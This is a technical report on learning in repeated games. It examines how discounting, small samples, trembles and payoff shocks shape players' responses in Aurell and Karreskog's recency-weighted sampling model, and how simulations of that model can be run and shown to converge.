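Discounting over an infinite past requires a history of play from before the first round. Aurell and Karreskog invent one, and suggest giving all actions equal shares when the first players know nothing. Some values of β make equal shares impossible. With two actions and a β of 0.4, the newest play alone has a weight of 0.6, so each action's share is always at least 0.6 or at most 0.4. With n actions, every combination of shares is possible once β is at least 1 − 1/n. Aurell and Karreskog's main theorems assume a β above that level, which is 2/3 for Rock-Paper-Scissors.

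A modeller can start a simulation from any p without writing out a history, but how long the starting point lasts matters more. After t rounds, the initial record still has weight βᵗ. This falls below 10 per cent after 22 rounds when β is 0.9, but only after 2,302 rounds when β is 0.999. The results of a simulation of a few hundred rounds with a long memory therefore mostly reflect its starting point.

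In fictitious play, the size of the initial counts determines how strongly a player holds the initial belief. In *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026), these counts add up to one observation. A modeller can also choose the strength of the initial belief in a discounted record by keeping a running total n of the weights. Each round, n becomes βn + 1, where β is the discount factor, and the newest play then gets weight 1/n. If the initial belief counts as one observation, the weight on the newest play starts large and shrinks towards 1 − β. At β = 0.999, the initial belief has less than 1 per cent of the weight after 100 rounds.

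The constant-step recursion is the special case in which n starts at 1/(1 − β) and stays there. With a constant β of 0.999, the first players therefore behave as if they had already seen 1,000 rounds. This assumption may suit a house market with a long public history, but it is odd for students who have just read an experiment's instructions.

### What discounting is good for

If opponents played a fixed mixed strategy, as fictitious play assumes, discarding any observation would only add noise. Williams (2018), in *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play*, justifies a constant step size, which gives older play less weight, by pointing out that real opponents are also learning. He adds that this discounted rule is optimal only in some special cases.

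When an opponent's play drifts, a higher β makes a player's record less noisy but further out of date. Suppose the probability of heads is near one half and rises by half a percentage point each round. With β = 0.9, the record runs 5 points behind on average and fluctuates by about 11 points. With β = 0.95, the lag is 10 points and the noise 8. The typical total error is smallest, at about 12 points, when β is near 0.93. If the drift is ten times slower, the best β is about 0.98. *Incremental Roseland* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb for streams of data in general, which is to match the effective window to the stretch over which the data stay roughly the same.

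Exponential discounting eventually gives the best linear forecast when a quantity follows a random walk and the forecaster observes it with noise of constant size. An opponent's mixture does not fit this model, because its probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and it changes as the opponent reacts to the player's own actions.

Discounting also means that beliefs never stop moving. With equal weights, each new observation changes beliefs less, and they typically converge with probability one. Williams shows that with the constant step that discounting produces, beliefs converge only in distribution, meaning that the long-run probability of finding them in each region settles down. If there are several equilibria, a run of chance events will occasionally move play from one to another.

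Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. If the aim is to describe people, it may be an advantage, since they do seem to give recent experience a lot of weight. In *Recency, Records and Recaps*, Fudenberg and Peysakhovich ran an experiment on a simple decision in which the other side knows more about what is for sale. Learning models that heavily discounted the past explained behaviour better than several equilibrium concepts, and giving subjects a record of past outcomes did little to move them towards the best choice. So a complete public record does not guarantee that people will weight all past outcomes equally.

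### A guarantee for players who discount

Without assuming anything about the opponent, one way to judge whether discounting past play is a mistake is to compare the player's earnings with what the best single action in hindsight would have earned. A learning rule is universally consistent, or Hannan consistent, if a player using it earns about as much per round in the long run as that action would have, however the opponent behaves.

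Plain fictitious play fails this test, as *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) notes. For example, either of the two players who swapped actions every round and never matched would have averaged one half by sticking to one action against the same opposing plays.

Fudenberg and Levine (2014), in *Recency, Consistent Learning, and Nash Equilibrium*, extend the test to players who discount. They weight each round's earnings, both the player's and those of the best fixed action, by β to the power of the round's age. This makes the test harder to pass, because success long ago cannot make up for a bad recent run. At β = 0.99, the last 69 rounds have half the total weight.

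Best-responding to the discounted record fails the weighted test as well. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who knows the row player's rule can always show the other side, so the row player loses 1 every round. Over the same rounds, one of the two fixed actions earns at least 0. The cure is to randomise when the expected payoffs are close. Fudenberg and Levine's rule works like this, as they set out in the working paper, *Learning with Recency Bias* (2013):

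1. Keep a discounted record of what happened.
2. Give each mixed strategy a score, equal to its expected payoff against the record plus ζ times a bonus for spreading probability across actions.
3. Play the mixture with the highest score.

The bonus rises so steeply as an action's probability increases from zero that every action keeps some probability. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, has this property. If the row player's record is 60 per cent heads, then with entropy as the bonus the row player plays heads with probability 0.69 when ζ is 0.5 and 0.98 when ζ is 0.1.

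If no payoff is larger than U in size, the weighted shortfall after t rounds is at most

7U[βᵗ/(1 − βᵗ) + ζ + B(1 − β)/ζ],

where B is a constant that depends only on the choice of bonus. The first term comes from the initial belief and dies away. The second is the cost of randomising when one action is clearly better. The third comes from being one round behind. A player who could respond to the record with the newest play already in it would avoid this part of the shortfall. The actual player misses that play, which moves the record by at most order 1 − β, and a small ζ makes the response more sensitive to such a move.

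So ζ should be neither large nor tiny. The best choice is √(B(1 − β)), which gives a long-run bound of 14U√(B(1 − β)). Halving this bound requires making the step size, 1 − β, four times smaller. The bound is also weak when memory is short. The shortfall can never exceed 2U, so if B were 1, the bound would be uninformative for any β below about 0.98. The bound covers the worst case over all possible opponents, and a player with β = 0.9 may do much better in practice.

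The test is also limited, since it compares the player only with fixed actions. The patient row player exploited the column player by alternating Up and Down, but the column player still passes the test because always choosing Right was the best fixed action.

Fudenberg and Levine also connect discounting to finite memory. A player has M slots, each holding one past observation. Each round the player picks some slots at random, clears each of them with a fixed probability, and fills the cleared slots with the newest observation. If the player has 1,000 slots, picks all of them and clears each with probability 0.1, about a tenth of the memory is replaced each round, as with a β of 0.9. As M grows, the contents of the slots get arbitrarily close to the discounted record on average. Unlike Young's list, this memory does not need to be ordered, because the player discards observations at random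 instead of by age. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026), in *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, also study people who recall a random subset of their past.

With this memory, Fudenberg and Levine construct rules that pass the weighted test and also converge to a strict equilibrium with probability one, provided the game has one in which every player would lose enough by deviating. Players follow the smoothed rule unless all the slots hold the same observation and the rule already puts nearly all its probability on one action, in which case they choose that action for certain. So once every player's memory contains only a strict equilibrium, play never leaves it.

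The proof relies on some chance, from any starting point, that everyone plays the equilibrium and every slot turns over in the same round. With 1,000 slots and a clearing probability of 0.1, the chance that all of a player's slots turn over in one round is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Play may well converge faster by other routes, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also does not cover Matching Pennies, which has no strict equilibrium.

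### Letting the data set β

All of this leaves the modeller to choose β. *Online Spectral Density Estimation* (2025), on tracking changing signals, states that there is no clear way to set a forgetting factor in advance, and adjusts it as data arrive. Smyrnakis and Leslie (2011) had already done this for games in *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play*. After each round, their player calculates how probable the opponent's action was under the previous belief and whether a slightly larger or smaller β would have made it more probable, then moves β a small step in that direction.

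The calculation has a simple interpretation. The discounted count of an action is a sum of terms βʲ, one for each time the opponent played it j rounds ago. For a constant β, the derivative of the log-probability of the action is

(average age of that action in the record − average age of all plays)/β,

with both averages using the discounted weights. If the opponent has just repeated something from long ago, the player was discounting too fast and β goes up. If the action is a recent habit, β goes down.

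Suppose an opponent has played A, A, A, B, B and β is 0.8. The weighted average age is 2.9 rounds for A, 0.4 for B and 1.6 overall. The derivative is −1.4 if the opponent plays B next and +1.6 if they play A. Smyrnakis and Leslie multiply the derivative by 0.0001, so a single round barely changes β.

Smyrnakis and Leslie chose that multiplier by testing the method on opponents with known strategies. One opponent's mixture changed smoothly over 1,000 rounds. Multipliers above 0.001 pushed β towards 0 or 1, so the player either relied almost entirely on the latest action or weighted all past actions almost equally. Starting β above 0.98 quickly led to equal weighting. Another opponent switched abruptly from one action to the other after 250 rounds and back after 750. With β starting at 0.95, the player followed the first switch, but β then reached 1 and the player missed the second. They settled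 on starting values between 0.8 and 0.9, so the method still needs tuning. In the smooth test, a constant β of 0.95 would also have tracked the opponent well.

They then used the rule in games where several players share a goal. In a three-player game with a best possible payoff of 100, the adaptive rule averaged 95.3 over 1,000 rounds, a fixed β of 0.9 averaged 91.7, and equal weighting averaged 70.3. Over 200 rounds the adaptive rule beat the fixed one by much more, 90.1 to 63.1.

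The results were less clear when the players were ambulances choosing which incident to attend. With 20 ambulances and five incidents, the adaptive rule rescued everyone in 83 per cent of trials, against 48.5 per cent for the fixed β. With ten ambulances and three incidents, the fixed β did better, rescuing everyone in 95.5 per cent of trials against 82 per cent. Smyrnakis and Leslie describe their rule as similar or better in all the tests, which is true of its speed and overall cost but not of how often it rescued everyone.

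An adaptive β also makes the state larger, because predicting the next round requires each player's current β, the discounted counts and their derivatives, as well as the shares. The recency-weighted sampling process keeps β fixed, so p alone is enough.

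## Choosing the mistakes and the sample size

Once β is fixed, the modeller still has to choose a response function, which gives the probability of each action at every possible record. Let x be the share of heads in the column player's record in Matching Pennies. A row player who best-responds to the whole record does opposite things at x = 0.499 and x = 0.501, which is implausible for people. Aurell and Karreskog soften this jump by having players respond to small samples and sometimes make mistakes. The main alternative is to add random shocks to the players' payoffs.

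### From a jump to a curve

If a player draws k plays from the record, the number of heads in the sample follows a binomial distribution, written Bin(k, x). The probability of exactly i heads is C(k, i)xⁱ(1 − x)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of k. With two actions, the player's best response is heads if the sample contains more than some cutoff number M of heads. Adding trembles, Aurell and Karreskog get a probability of heads of

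(1 − ε)·P(Bin(k, x) > M) + ε/2.

In Matching Pennies with an odd k, M is (k − 1)/2, so the row player follows the majority of the sample. Suppose x is 0.6 and k is 3. The sample contains two heads with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432 and three with probability 0.216, so the player chooses heads with probability 0.648. If ε is 0.05, the probability of heads becomes 0.95 × 0.648 + 0.025 = 0.641.

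| Sample size | Probability of heads at x = 0.6, no trembles | With ε = 0.05 | Slope at x = 1/2, no trembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.641 | 1.50 |
| 21 | 0.826 | 0.809 | 3.70 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 8.04 |
| Whole record | 1 | 0.975 | A jump |

Sampling turns the jump in the best response into a curve. With mistakes alone, the jump remains but runs from 0.025 to 0.975 instead of from 0 to 1.

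*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) shows that if matching on A gives a payoff of u and matching on B gives 1, A is a best response when at least k/(u + 1) of the k draws are A. In the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1, this cutoff is a third of the sample. Because a sample contains whole numbers of plays, small changes in k can matter a lot. When the record is one third A, a player who saw all of it would be indifferent, but a player who samples chooses A with probability 0.33 if k is 1, 0.56 if k is 2 (where one A is enough) and 0.41 if k is 4.

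With three or more actions there is no single cutoff, so one has to work out the best response to every possible sample. In the unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors game with k = 2, a player chooses rock after drawing two scissors or one rock and one scissors. If r, p and s are the shares of the three actions in the record, a player chooses rock with probability s² + 2rs, paper with probability r² + 2rp and scissors with probability p² + 2ps. When the record matches the equilibrium mixture of 28, 31 and 41 per cent, players choose rock, paper and scissors 39, 25 and 35 per cent of the time.

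Players can draw samples of different sizes. In *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015) let the number of draws, k, vary at random, so the response function is a weighted average of the functions for each k. If half the players draw once and half draw 21 times, the probability of heads at x = 0.6 is 0.713.

### How steep the curve is

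The slope of the response function measures how strongly play reacts to a small change in the record, and this affects whether play settles down or cycles.

Suppose x rises by a tiny amount d. Each of the k draws then has an extra chance d of being heads instead of tails. One changed draw affects the player's choice only if the other k − 1 draws are evenly split. For odd k, the slope at x = 1/2 is therefore k times the probability of an even split:

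k·C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)/2ᵏ⁻¹.

For k = 3 the slope is 3 × 2/4 = 1.5. For large k it is close to √(2k/π), which gives 3.66 at k = 21, where the exact value is 3.70. Doubling the slope therefore takes about four times as many draws. Trembles multiply the slope by 1 − ε.

Similarly, the slope in any game with two actions is never more than (1 − ε)k, because changing one draw affects the player's choice with probability at most 1. The slope reaches this limit when a single sampled entry of an action is enough to change the player's choice and the record contains almost none of that action. Aurell and Karreskog prove a looser bound for games of any size, (1 − ε)k times the number of the opponent's actions. In Matching Pennies with 21 draws and ε = 0.05, that bound is 39.9 and the steepest actual slope is 3.5. Their convergence proof only requires the slope to have some finite limit.

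In *Social Learning and the Shadow of the Past*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) apply the same idea to any rule that bases an action on a sample. They consider a very large population in which newcomers observe a random number of past actions. For any two starting states, the newcomers' behaviour differs by at most the difference between the states times the average number of actions observed. If this average is below one, the difference shrinks every period, so the population ends up behaving the same way wherever it started.

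In one example with two technologies, 99 per cent of newcomers each copy one random person. If the other 1 per cent see nobody and pick at random, the average sample size is 0.99 and the population always ends up evenly divided. If they instead follow the majority among three people, the average is 1.02 and everyone ends up using whichever technology was ahead at the start.

A player who trembles ignores the sample, so their sample size is effectively zero. With k = 1 and ε = 0.05, the average sample size is 0.95, which is below 1, so on average the starting record eventually has no effect, whatever the game. With two or more draws and rare trembles, the average is above 1, and this argument no longer shows that the starting record's effect disappears.

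### Samples that end in a tie

When k is even in Matching Pennies, the sample can split evenly, and the player then picks either action with equal probability. The response function is exactly the same as with k − 1 draws. The last draw can change the response only if one action leads by a single entry in the earlier draws and the last draw creates a tie. Ties are equally likely after a lead for heads and after a lead for tails, because both cases need the same total number of heads and tails, so the effects of breaking the ties cancel.

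So k = 2 is no better than k = 1, and the samples of 20 in Aurell and Karreskog's simulations give the same response function as samples of 19. This also fills a small gap in their theory. Their proof that average play has a single resting point in games like Matching Pennies excludes sample sizes that can produce ties, such as 20, but it covers 19, so the result holds for 20 as well.

Ties do not cancel out as neatly in other games. In the coordination game they occur when k is a multiple of three, because a sample that is one third A leaves the player indifferent. Unless the modeller wants to study ties, it is simplest to choose a k that avoids them.

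### Shocks to payoffs

Stochastic fictitious play, which Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps introduced in 1993, makes choices random without sampling or trembles. In the version Williams uses, each player sees a random shock to the payoff of each of their own actions just before choosing. The shocks average zero, and the opponent cannot see them. The player uses the whole record to work out each action's expected payoff, adds the shock, and picks the action with the highest total. The idea goes back to John Harsanyi's 1973 argument that a mixed strategy can describe people who each have a definite private reason for what they do.

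If the shocks have a type of extreme value distribution with parameter λ, the result is the logit response, where the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). With two actions whose expected payoffs differ by d, the better one has probability

1/(1 + exp(−λd)).

If the shocks are normal with standard deviation σ, the result is the probit response, Φ(d/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The √2 appears because the choice depends on the difference between two independent shocks. A larger λ or a smaller σ means smaller shocks and choices closer to an exact best response. Ties have probability zero because the shocks are continuous.

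The logit response can also describe players who randomise on purpose. In Fudenberg and Levine's rule, players receive a bonus for spreading probability across actions. When that bonus is entropy weighted by ζ, the rule is the logit response with λ = 1/ζ. The same choice probabilities could therefore come from private reasons or deliberate randomising, and we could not tell which from data on choices alone.

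To compare the curves' shapes, one can choose parameters that give them the same slope at x = 1/2. In Matching Pennies, d is 4x − 2 for the row player, so the logit slope at that point is λ. Setting λ to 3.7 or σ to 0.305 matches the slope for samples of 21. The table shows how often the row player then chooses tails, the worse action, when heads is the majority in the record.

| Source of mistakes | Record 60% heads | Record 80% heads | Record all heads |
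|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of 21 | 17.4% | 0.1% | Never |
| Trembles, ε = 0.05, whole record | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Samples of 21 and trembles | 19.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Logit shocks | 18.5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| Probit shocks | 17.7% | 0.3% | 0.0002% |

The three smooth responses are nearly the same when the record is close to even, so data from such records would hardly distinguish them. The responses differ by large factors when one action is clearly better.

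### Where the mistakes differ

When the record contains only one action, every sample is the same and sampling adds no noise. Even when the record is 90 per cent heads, the chance that a sample of 21 has a majority of tails is only about one in 740,000. If players in a coordination game have a record of nothing but A, they will play A forever unless they tremble or receive payoff shocks. So a model with sampling needs another source of mistakes for play to move between equilibria. Aurell and Karreskog also need one to prove that the starting record eventually stops mattering, because their proof requires every action to have some minimum probability at every record. Trembles and logit responses both satisfy this condition.

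Williams describes mistakes caused by payoff shocks as directed, because players choose an action less often the more payoff they would lose by it. Trembles don't depend on this loss. If the payoffs in Matching Pennies were ten times larger, players who sample or tremble would make as many mistakes as before, but logit players with the same shocks, facing a record of 60 per cent heads, would choose tails about once in 2.7 million rounds instead of 18.5 per cent of the time. This difference changes which equilibrium lasts longest in some games.

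Sampling can make mistakes common even when they cause large average losses. Suppose a risky action earns 1 against Left and loses 100 against Right, while a safe action always earns 0. If the opponent plays Right 5 per cent of the time, the risky action loses 4.05 on average. But 34 per cent of samples of 21 contain no Right, and a player who sees such a sample chooses the risky action. A player with logit shocks and λ = 3.7 would choose it about three times in ten million.

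There is some evidence that people make this sort of mistake. In their work on limited memory, Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave too little weight to rare events when they learned the probabilities from experience, but not when the experimenters told them the probabilities. Small samples can explain this difference, but payoff shocks would affect both groups in the same way.

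A strictly dominated action earns less than some other action whatever the opponent does. In the teaching game, where Down always earns one more than Up, no sample can make Up a best response, so players who only sample never choose it. Players who tremble with ε = 0.05 choose it 2.5 per cent of the time. Players with logit shocks and λ = 3.7 choose it 2.4 per cent of the time at every record, because the difference in payoffs never changes.

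The choice of sample size depends on what players sample. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) distinguishes action-sampling, which this report's model uses, from payoff-sampling, in which a player tries each action k times and picks the one that earned more in total. Payoff-sampling suits people who do not know the payoff table or cannot see what their opponents did. In Matching Pennies, k trials of each action lead to the same choices as 2k draws from the record under action-sampling.

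The two differ greatly for dominated actions. Suppose the column player in the teaching game plays Left and Right equally often, and the row player tries Up and Down once each. With probability one quarter, the row player faces Right when trying Up and earns 3, and faces Left when trying Down and earns 2. The row player then chooses Up, although Down earns more against either column action.

### Samples that are too small

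With k = 1, the player responds to a single sampled action as if the opponent were certain to play it. In the coordination game, the player copies the sampled action, so it doesn't matter that A's payoff is twice B's. In the unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors game, the player responds the same way whether the payoff for a loss is −2 or −3.

The player may also never find a good action. Aurell and Karreskog give this example:

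| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −100 | −100, 2 |
| 2 | −100, 2 | 2, −100 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The row player's third action earns a safe 1. It is the best response whenever the column player's probability of playing 1 is between about 1 and 99 per cent. But it is never the best response to a single observed action, because matching that action earns 2. Players with k = 1 who start with no 3s in the record therefore never choose 3 except by mistake. When both players choose 1 and 2 equally often, each loses 49 per round on average. If the row player chose 3 instead, it would earn 1 and the column player would lose nothing.

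A second draw is enough to avoid this trap. If the sample contains both a 1 and a 2, the safe action is the best response. At an even record, players with k = 2 choose it half the time, and players with k = 10 choose it 99.8 per cent of the time.

A larger sample can also let players discover an equilibrium that is better for both of them. The following game comes from Kah and Walzl (2015), in *Stochastic stability in a learning dynamic with best response to noisy play*:

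| | r | l | m₁ | m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0, 8 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| D | 0, 8 | 1, 0 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| U | 15, 15 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose k is 1 and the record contains only M and D for the row player and l, m₁ and m₂ for the column player. The column player answers M with l or m₁ and answers D with m₂. The row player answers l and m₁ with D and answers m₂ with M. Without trembles, the players never reach (U, r), where both earn 15. With k = 2, the column player sometimes draws one M and one D. Against that sample, r earns 8 and every other action earns 5, so the column player chooses r. The row player can then draw r and answer with U.

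The theory of which actions survive in the long run relies on minimal CURB blocks. A CURB block gives each player a subset of actions that contains all their best responses to beliefs concentrated on the block, and it is minimal if it contains no smaller CURB block. A player with a small sample cannot form all of those beliefs. With k = 2, for example, an action's share of the sample can only be 0, one half or 1. Aurell and Karreskog therefore define k-CURB blocks, which only need to contain the best responses to samples of size k from the block. In the last two games, the actions that trap players with k = 1 form k-CURB blocks but not CURB blocks.

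Aurell and Karreskog expect a fairly small k to be enough for the two kinds of block to coincide in most settings. Listing the best response to every possible sample is an easy way to check a particular game. There are only k + 1 different samples when the opponent has two actions, and 231 when the opponent has three actions and k = 20.

### Players who expect mistakes

So far, players treat their sample as an exact description of what the opponent will do. If a sample contains no r, the player assumes that r is impossible. This matters when two actions earn the same against everything in the sample but one of them would be worse if something else happened. Kah and Walzl discuss this game, which they take from Larry Samuelson:

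| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| D | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player always prefers l. The row player should prefer U, which is never worse than D and is better against r. But U and D tie against a sample containing only l, so the row player chooses D half the time.

The column player's own trembles do not solve this. With ε = 0.05, the column player plays r in 2.5 per cent of rounds, and 60 per cent of samples of 20 rounds from the record contain no r. The row player then plays D with a probability of 31 per cent, including its own trembles. This probability rises towards one half as trembles become rarer.

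Players in Kah and Walzl's model combine their sample with a small probability that the opponent makes a mistake, either a uniformly random "typo" or a logit choice that favours mistakes that lose less payoff. Their beliefs then give every action of the opponent some probability, so D is strictly worse than U. Kah and Walzl prove more generally that no weakly dominated action, one that is never better than some other action and sometimes worse, survives in the long run in this model.

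They also point to an experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson in which groups of two voted on what to play in a coordination game. Players learned to coordinate on an equilibrium in which one member's vote was enough to adopt an action, so the other member was indifferent about how to vote. Ordinary best-response learning predicts that such an equilibrium is fragile because indifferent players drift away from it, but players who expect mistakes strictly prefer to vote for the equilibrium action.

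If no possible sample leads to a tie, expecting sufficiently rare mistakes does not change players' best responses, because there are only finitely many samples and each has a best response that is better than the alternatives by some margin. Where ties are possible, the effect can be large. In the coordination game with k = 3, a record that is one third A leads to A with probability 0.48 when players break ties evenly. If they expect even very rare mistakes, one A in the sample is enough to make A strictly better, and the probability rises to 0.70.

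In the recency-weighted sampling process, players who expect typos count some mistakes twice, because the record already contains their opponents' past mistakes. This makes little difference if ε and the expected rate of typos are both small and k is chosen to avoid ties.

### Samples as memories

Another justification for sampling is that people forget. Fudenberg and colleagues model one person who repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain outcomes. After t rounds, the person recalls each past experience independently with probability k/t (or with certainty if t is below k). The person then updates a prior belief as if the recalled experiences were the only ones, and picks the action that looks best.

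They call a distribution of actions a stochastic memory equilibrium if it reproduces itself. The actions determine the person's experiences, the recalled experiences determine the beliefs, and the best responses to those beliefs have the same distribution as the original actions. They prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists, and that if the action frequencies converge, they converge to such an equilibrium. They do not prove that the frequencies converge.

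In this model k is the average number of recalled experiences. The actual number varies from round to round, and after a long history it approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean k. The person therefore recalls nothing with probability of about e⁻ᵏ, which is 37 per cent when k is 1 and 5 per cent when k is 3.

Suppose that in Matching Pennies the row player's prior favours neither side and the record is 60 per cent heads. With k = 1, the player chooses heads with probability 0.57 under this recall rule and 0.60 with a fixed sample of one. With k = 21, the probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.83, so the difference is small for larger samples.

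The difference matters more when the record contains only heads. A player with a fixed sample would never choose tails, but one who recalls nothing chooses it half the time. With k = 3, the chance of recalling nothing and then choosing tails is 2.5 per cent, the same as the chance of tails from trembles with ε = 0.05. Forgetting everything can therefore act as a tremble, although its probability falls towards zero as k grows. If the prior favours one action, a player who recalls nothing is more likely to choose it, so these mistakes are no longer uniformly random.

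Because the person learns from their own choices, they know more about actions they take often. When payoffs are normally distributed, choices follow a mixture of probit responses whose noise depends on how many experiences with each action the person recalls. In Williams's model, the size of the shocks is fixed regardless of experience. More generally, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when action frequencies converge, the person behaves as if their tastes changed at random each round, although only their memories change.

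Limited recall can also make extra options harmful. In one example, one action always succeeds and another always fails, and the person recalls one experience on average. They choose the good action 82 per cent of the time. If a second action that always fails becomes available, this falls to 69 per cent. As k grows without limit, these mistakes disappear, and any limiting behaviour is a best response to beliefs that fit what the person's own choices reveal.

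This model can also describe a population in which each newcomer recalls or hears about some of earlier players' experiences, which is close to Aurell and Karreskog's setting. The model gives less support to discounting, because in the basic version every past experience is equally likely to be recalled. An extension makes recall more likely for the previous round's experience and any experience recalled in that round, but older experiences do not fade gradually as they do with β. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that letting an unlimited number of past rounds affect recall would complicate the analysis considerably.

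## Simulating the process and checking that it settles

Once β, k and ε are chosen, simulating the recency-weighted sampling process takes a few lines of code. It is harder to tell when the results no longer depend on the starting record.

### Three rounds by hand

A program follows the model's four steps but checks for a tremble first, because a player who trembles has no use for a sample:

1. Set a starting record, with one list of action shares for each player.
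2. For each player, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below ε, the player trembles.
3. Otherwise, the player draws k plays and best-responds to them.
4. When both players have chosen, update both lists of shares.
5. Store the new record and return to step 2.

Both players must choose before the program updates either player's shares. If it updates the row player's shares first, the column player samples from shares that already include the row player's newest action, and the players in the model then move in turn.

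The table follows a run of Matching Pennies with β = 0.8, k = 3 and ε = 0.1, starting from an even record. Each record gives the row player's share of heads, then the column player's.

| Round | Record before | Row player draws | Row plays | Column player draws | Column plays | Record after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | H, T, H | Heads | H, T, T | Heads | 0.60, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.60 | T, H, T | Tails | H, H, T | Tails | 0.48, 0.48 |
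| 3 | 0.48, 0.48 | Nothing (tremble) | Heads | H, T, H | Tails | 0.584, 0.384 |

In round 2 the column player's record leans towards heads, but the row player draws two tails and so plays tails. A program that already has the response function can skip the sampling. At the start of round 2 the row player chooses heads with probability 0.9 × 0.648 + 0.05 = 0.633, so the program can simulate the choice with one random number.

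### The transition rule

When a Markov process has finitely many states, a table can list the probability of moving from each state to each other one. The record can take a continuum of values, so a function called a transition kernel replaces the table. The kernel P(p, B) is the probability that the next record lies in the set B when the current record is p.

Only a few records are one step away from any given record. If the players have m₁ and m₂ actions, there are m₁m₂ pairs of actions and so at most m₁m₂ next records. From (0.60, 0.60) in the example there are four:

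| Row plays | Column plays | Next record | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.232 |
| Heads | Tails | 0.68, 0.48 | 0.401 |
| Tails | Heads | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.135 |
| Tails | Tails | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.232 |

Each probability is the product of the two players' response probabilities, because they sample independently. To find P(p, B), add up the probabilities of the next records that lie in B. If B contains all records in which both shares exceed one half, only the first row counts and P(p, B) is 0.232. In general,

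P(p, B) = Σ R₁(a₁ | p₂) R₂(a₂ | p₁) · 1[(βp₁ + (1 − β)a₁, βp₂ + (1 − β)a₂) is in B],

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions, Rᵢ is player i's response function, and the last factor is 1 if the new record is in B and 0 if not.

The number of possible records grows quickly, so people simulate the process instead of tracking every possibility. After ten rounds there can be 4¹⁰ records (about a million) in Matching Pennies and 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

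A distribution over records is invariant if one round of play leaves it unchanged. If the program draws its starting record from such a distribution, the record still changes from round to round, but its distribution is the same after any number of rounds.

### Why the starting record stops mattering

Aurell and Karreskog prove that if ε is above 0 and β is above 1 − 1/max(m₁, m₂), there is exactly one invariant distribution, and the distribution of the record approaches it from every starting record. After n rounds, the distance between the two is at most cθⁿ, for some constant c and some θ below 1. Such a process is called ergodic. One long run is then enough in principle to estimate the invariant distribution, because the share of rounds that the run spends in a region approaches the region's probability under that distribution.

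The proof tracks the expected value of a quantity f that depends on the record, such as the row player's expected payoff. Let f₁(p) be the expected value of f one round after the record is p, f₂(p) the expected value two rounds after, and so on. If fₙ approaches a constant as n grows, the starting record has almost no effect on the expected value of f many rounds later.

Two records move closer together when the same actions follow both, because the update multiplies the difference between them by β. The actions may differ, but the limit on the slope of the response function, a property called Lipschitz continuity, keeps the action probabilities close. If f never exceeds 1 in size, these two facts give

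steepest slope of f₁ ≤ β × (steepest slope of f) + λ,

where λ is a constant that grows with the sample size. If the slope of f starts below 2λ/(1 − β), it stays below that level however many rounds the calculation looks ahead.

The proof also needs play to be able to get close to any record from any starting record. Limited slopes alone are not enough, since a coordination game without trembles has them too. With trembles, each pair of actions has a probability of at least ε²/(m₁m₂) in every round, so any finite sequence of plays is possible from any record. A sequence that brings the record close to a given target can be built by working back from the newest play, which will have weight 1 − β, to the one before it, which will have weight (1 − β)β, and so on. Each weight in turn goes to the action furthest below its target share. After t weights, the unfilled shares add up to βᵗ, so with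 m actions at least one of them still lacks at least βᵗ/m. The next weight, (1 − β)βᵗ, fits into that gap if 1 − β is at most 1/m, which is where the condition on β comes from. After N such plays the original record has weight βᴺ, so the new record is within βᴺ of the target.

Suppose f is high at some record. Because its slope is limited, f is also high at nearby records. From any starting record, the process has at least some fixed chance of reaching these records within a fixed number of rounds. This raises the lowest expected value, so the gap between the highest and lowest expected values shrinks by a constant factor over each block of that many rounds.

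The proof's bound is too loose to show how long a simulation should run. With two actions per player and ε = 0.05, it guarantees each pair of actions a probability of only 0.000625 in each round. With β at 0.999, bringing the record within 0.05 of a target takes 2,995 chosen pairs in a row, and the guaranteed probability of that sequence is about 10⁻⁹⁵⁹⁶. Convergence is usually much faster than this suggests, because play rarely has to follow one exact path.

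### Measuring the distance

Aurell and Karreskog measure how far apart two distributions are by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Their theorem would be false with the more common measure, total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set.

In the simplest case, ε is 1, so each player ignores the record and tosses a fair coin, and β is 1/2. If the row player's share of heads starts at 0, it is 0 or 1/2 after one round, and 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 after two. After ten rounds it is equally likely to be any of 1,024 evenly spaced values. The invariant distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. To match it, the probability at each value has to spread over the gap to its right, moving an average distance of 1/2,048. This distance halves every round.

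The total variation distance stays at 1 in every round. The 1,024 values together have probability 1 after ten rounds but probability 0 under the uniform distribution, and the same holds for the longer list in any later round. In every game with trembles, the invariant distribution gives each single record probability 0, so the total variation distance from a single starting record is always 1. Aurell and Karreskog call their result uniform ergodicity, a name textbooks usually reserve for convergence in total variation.

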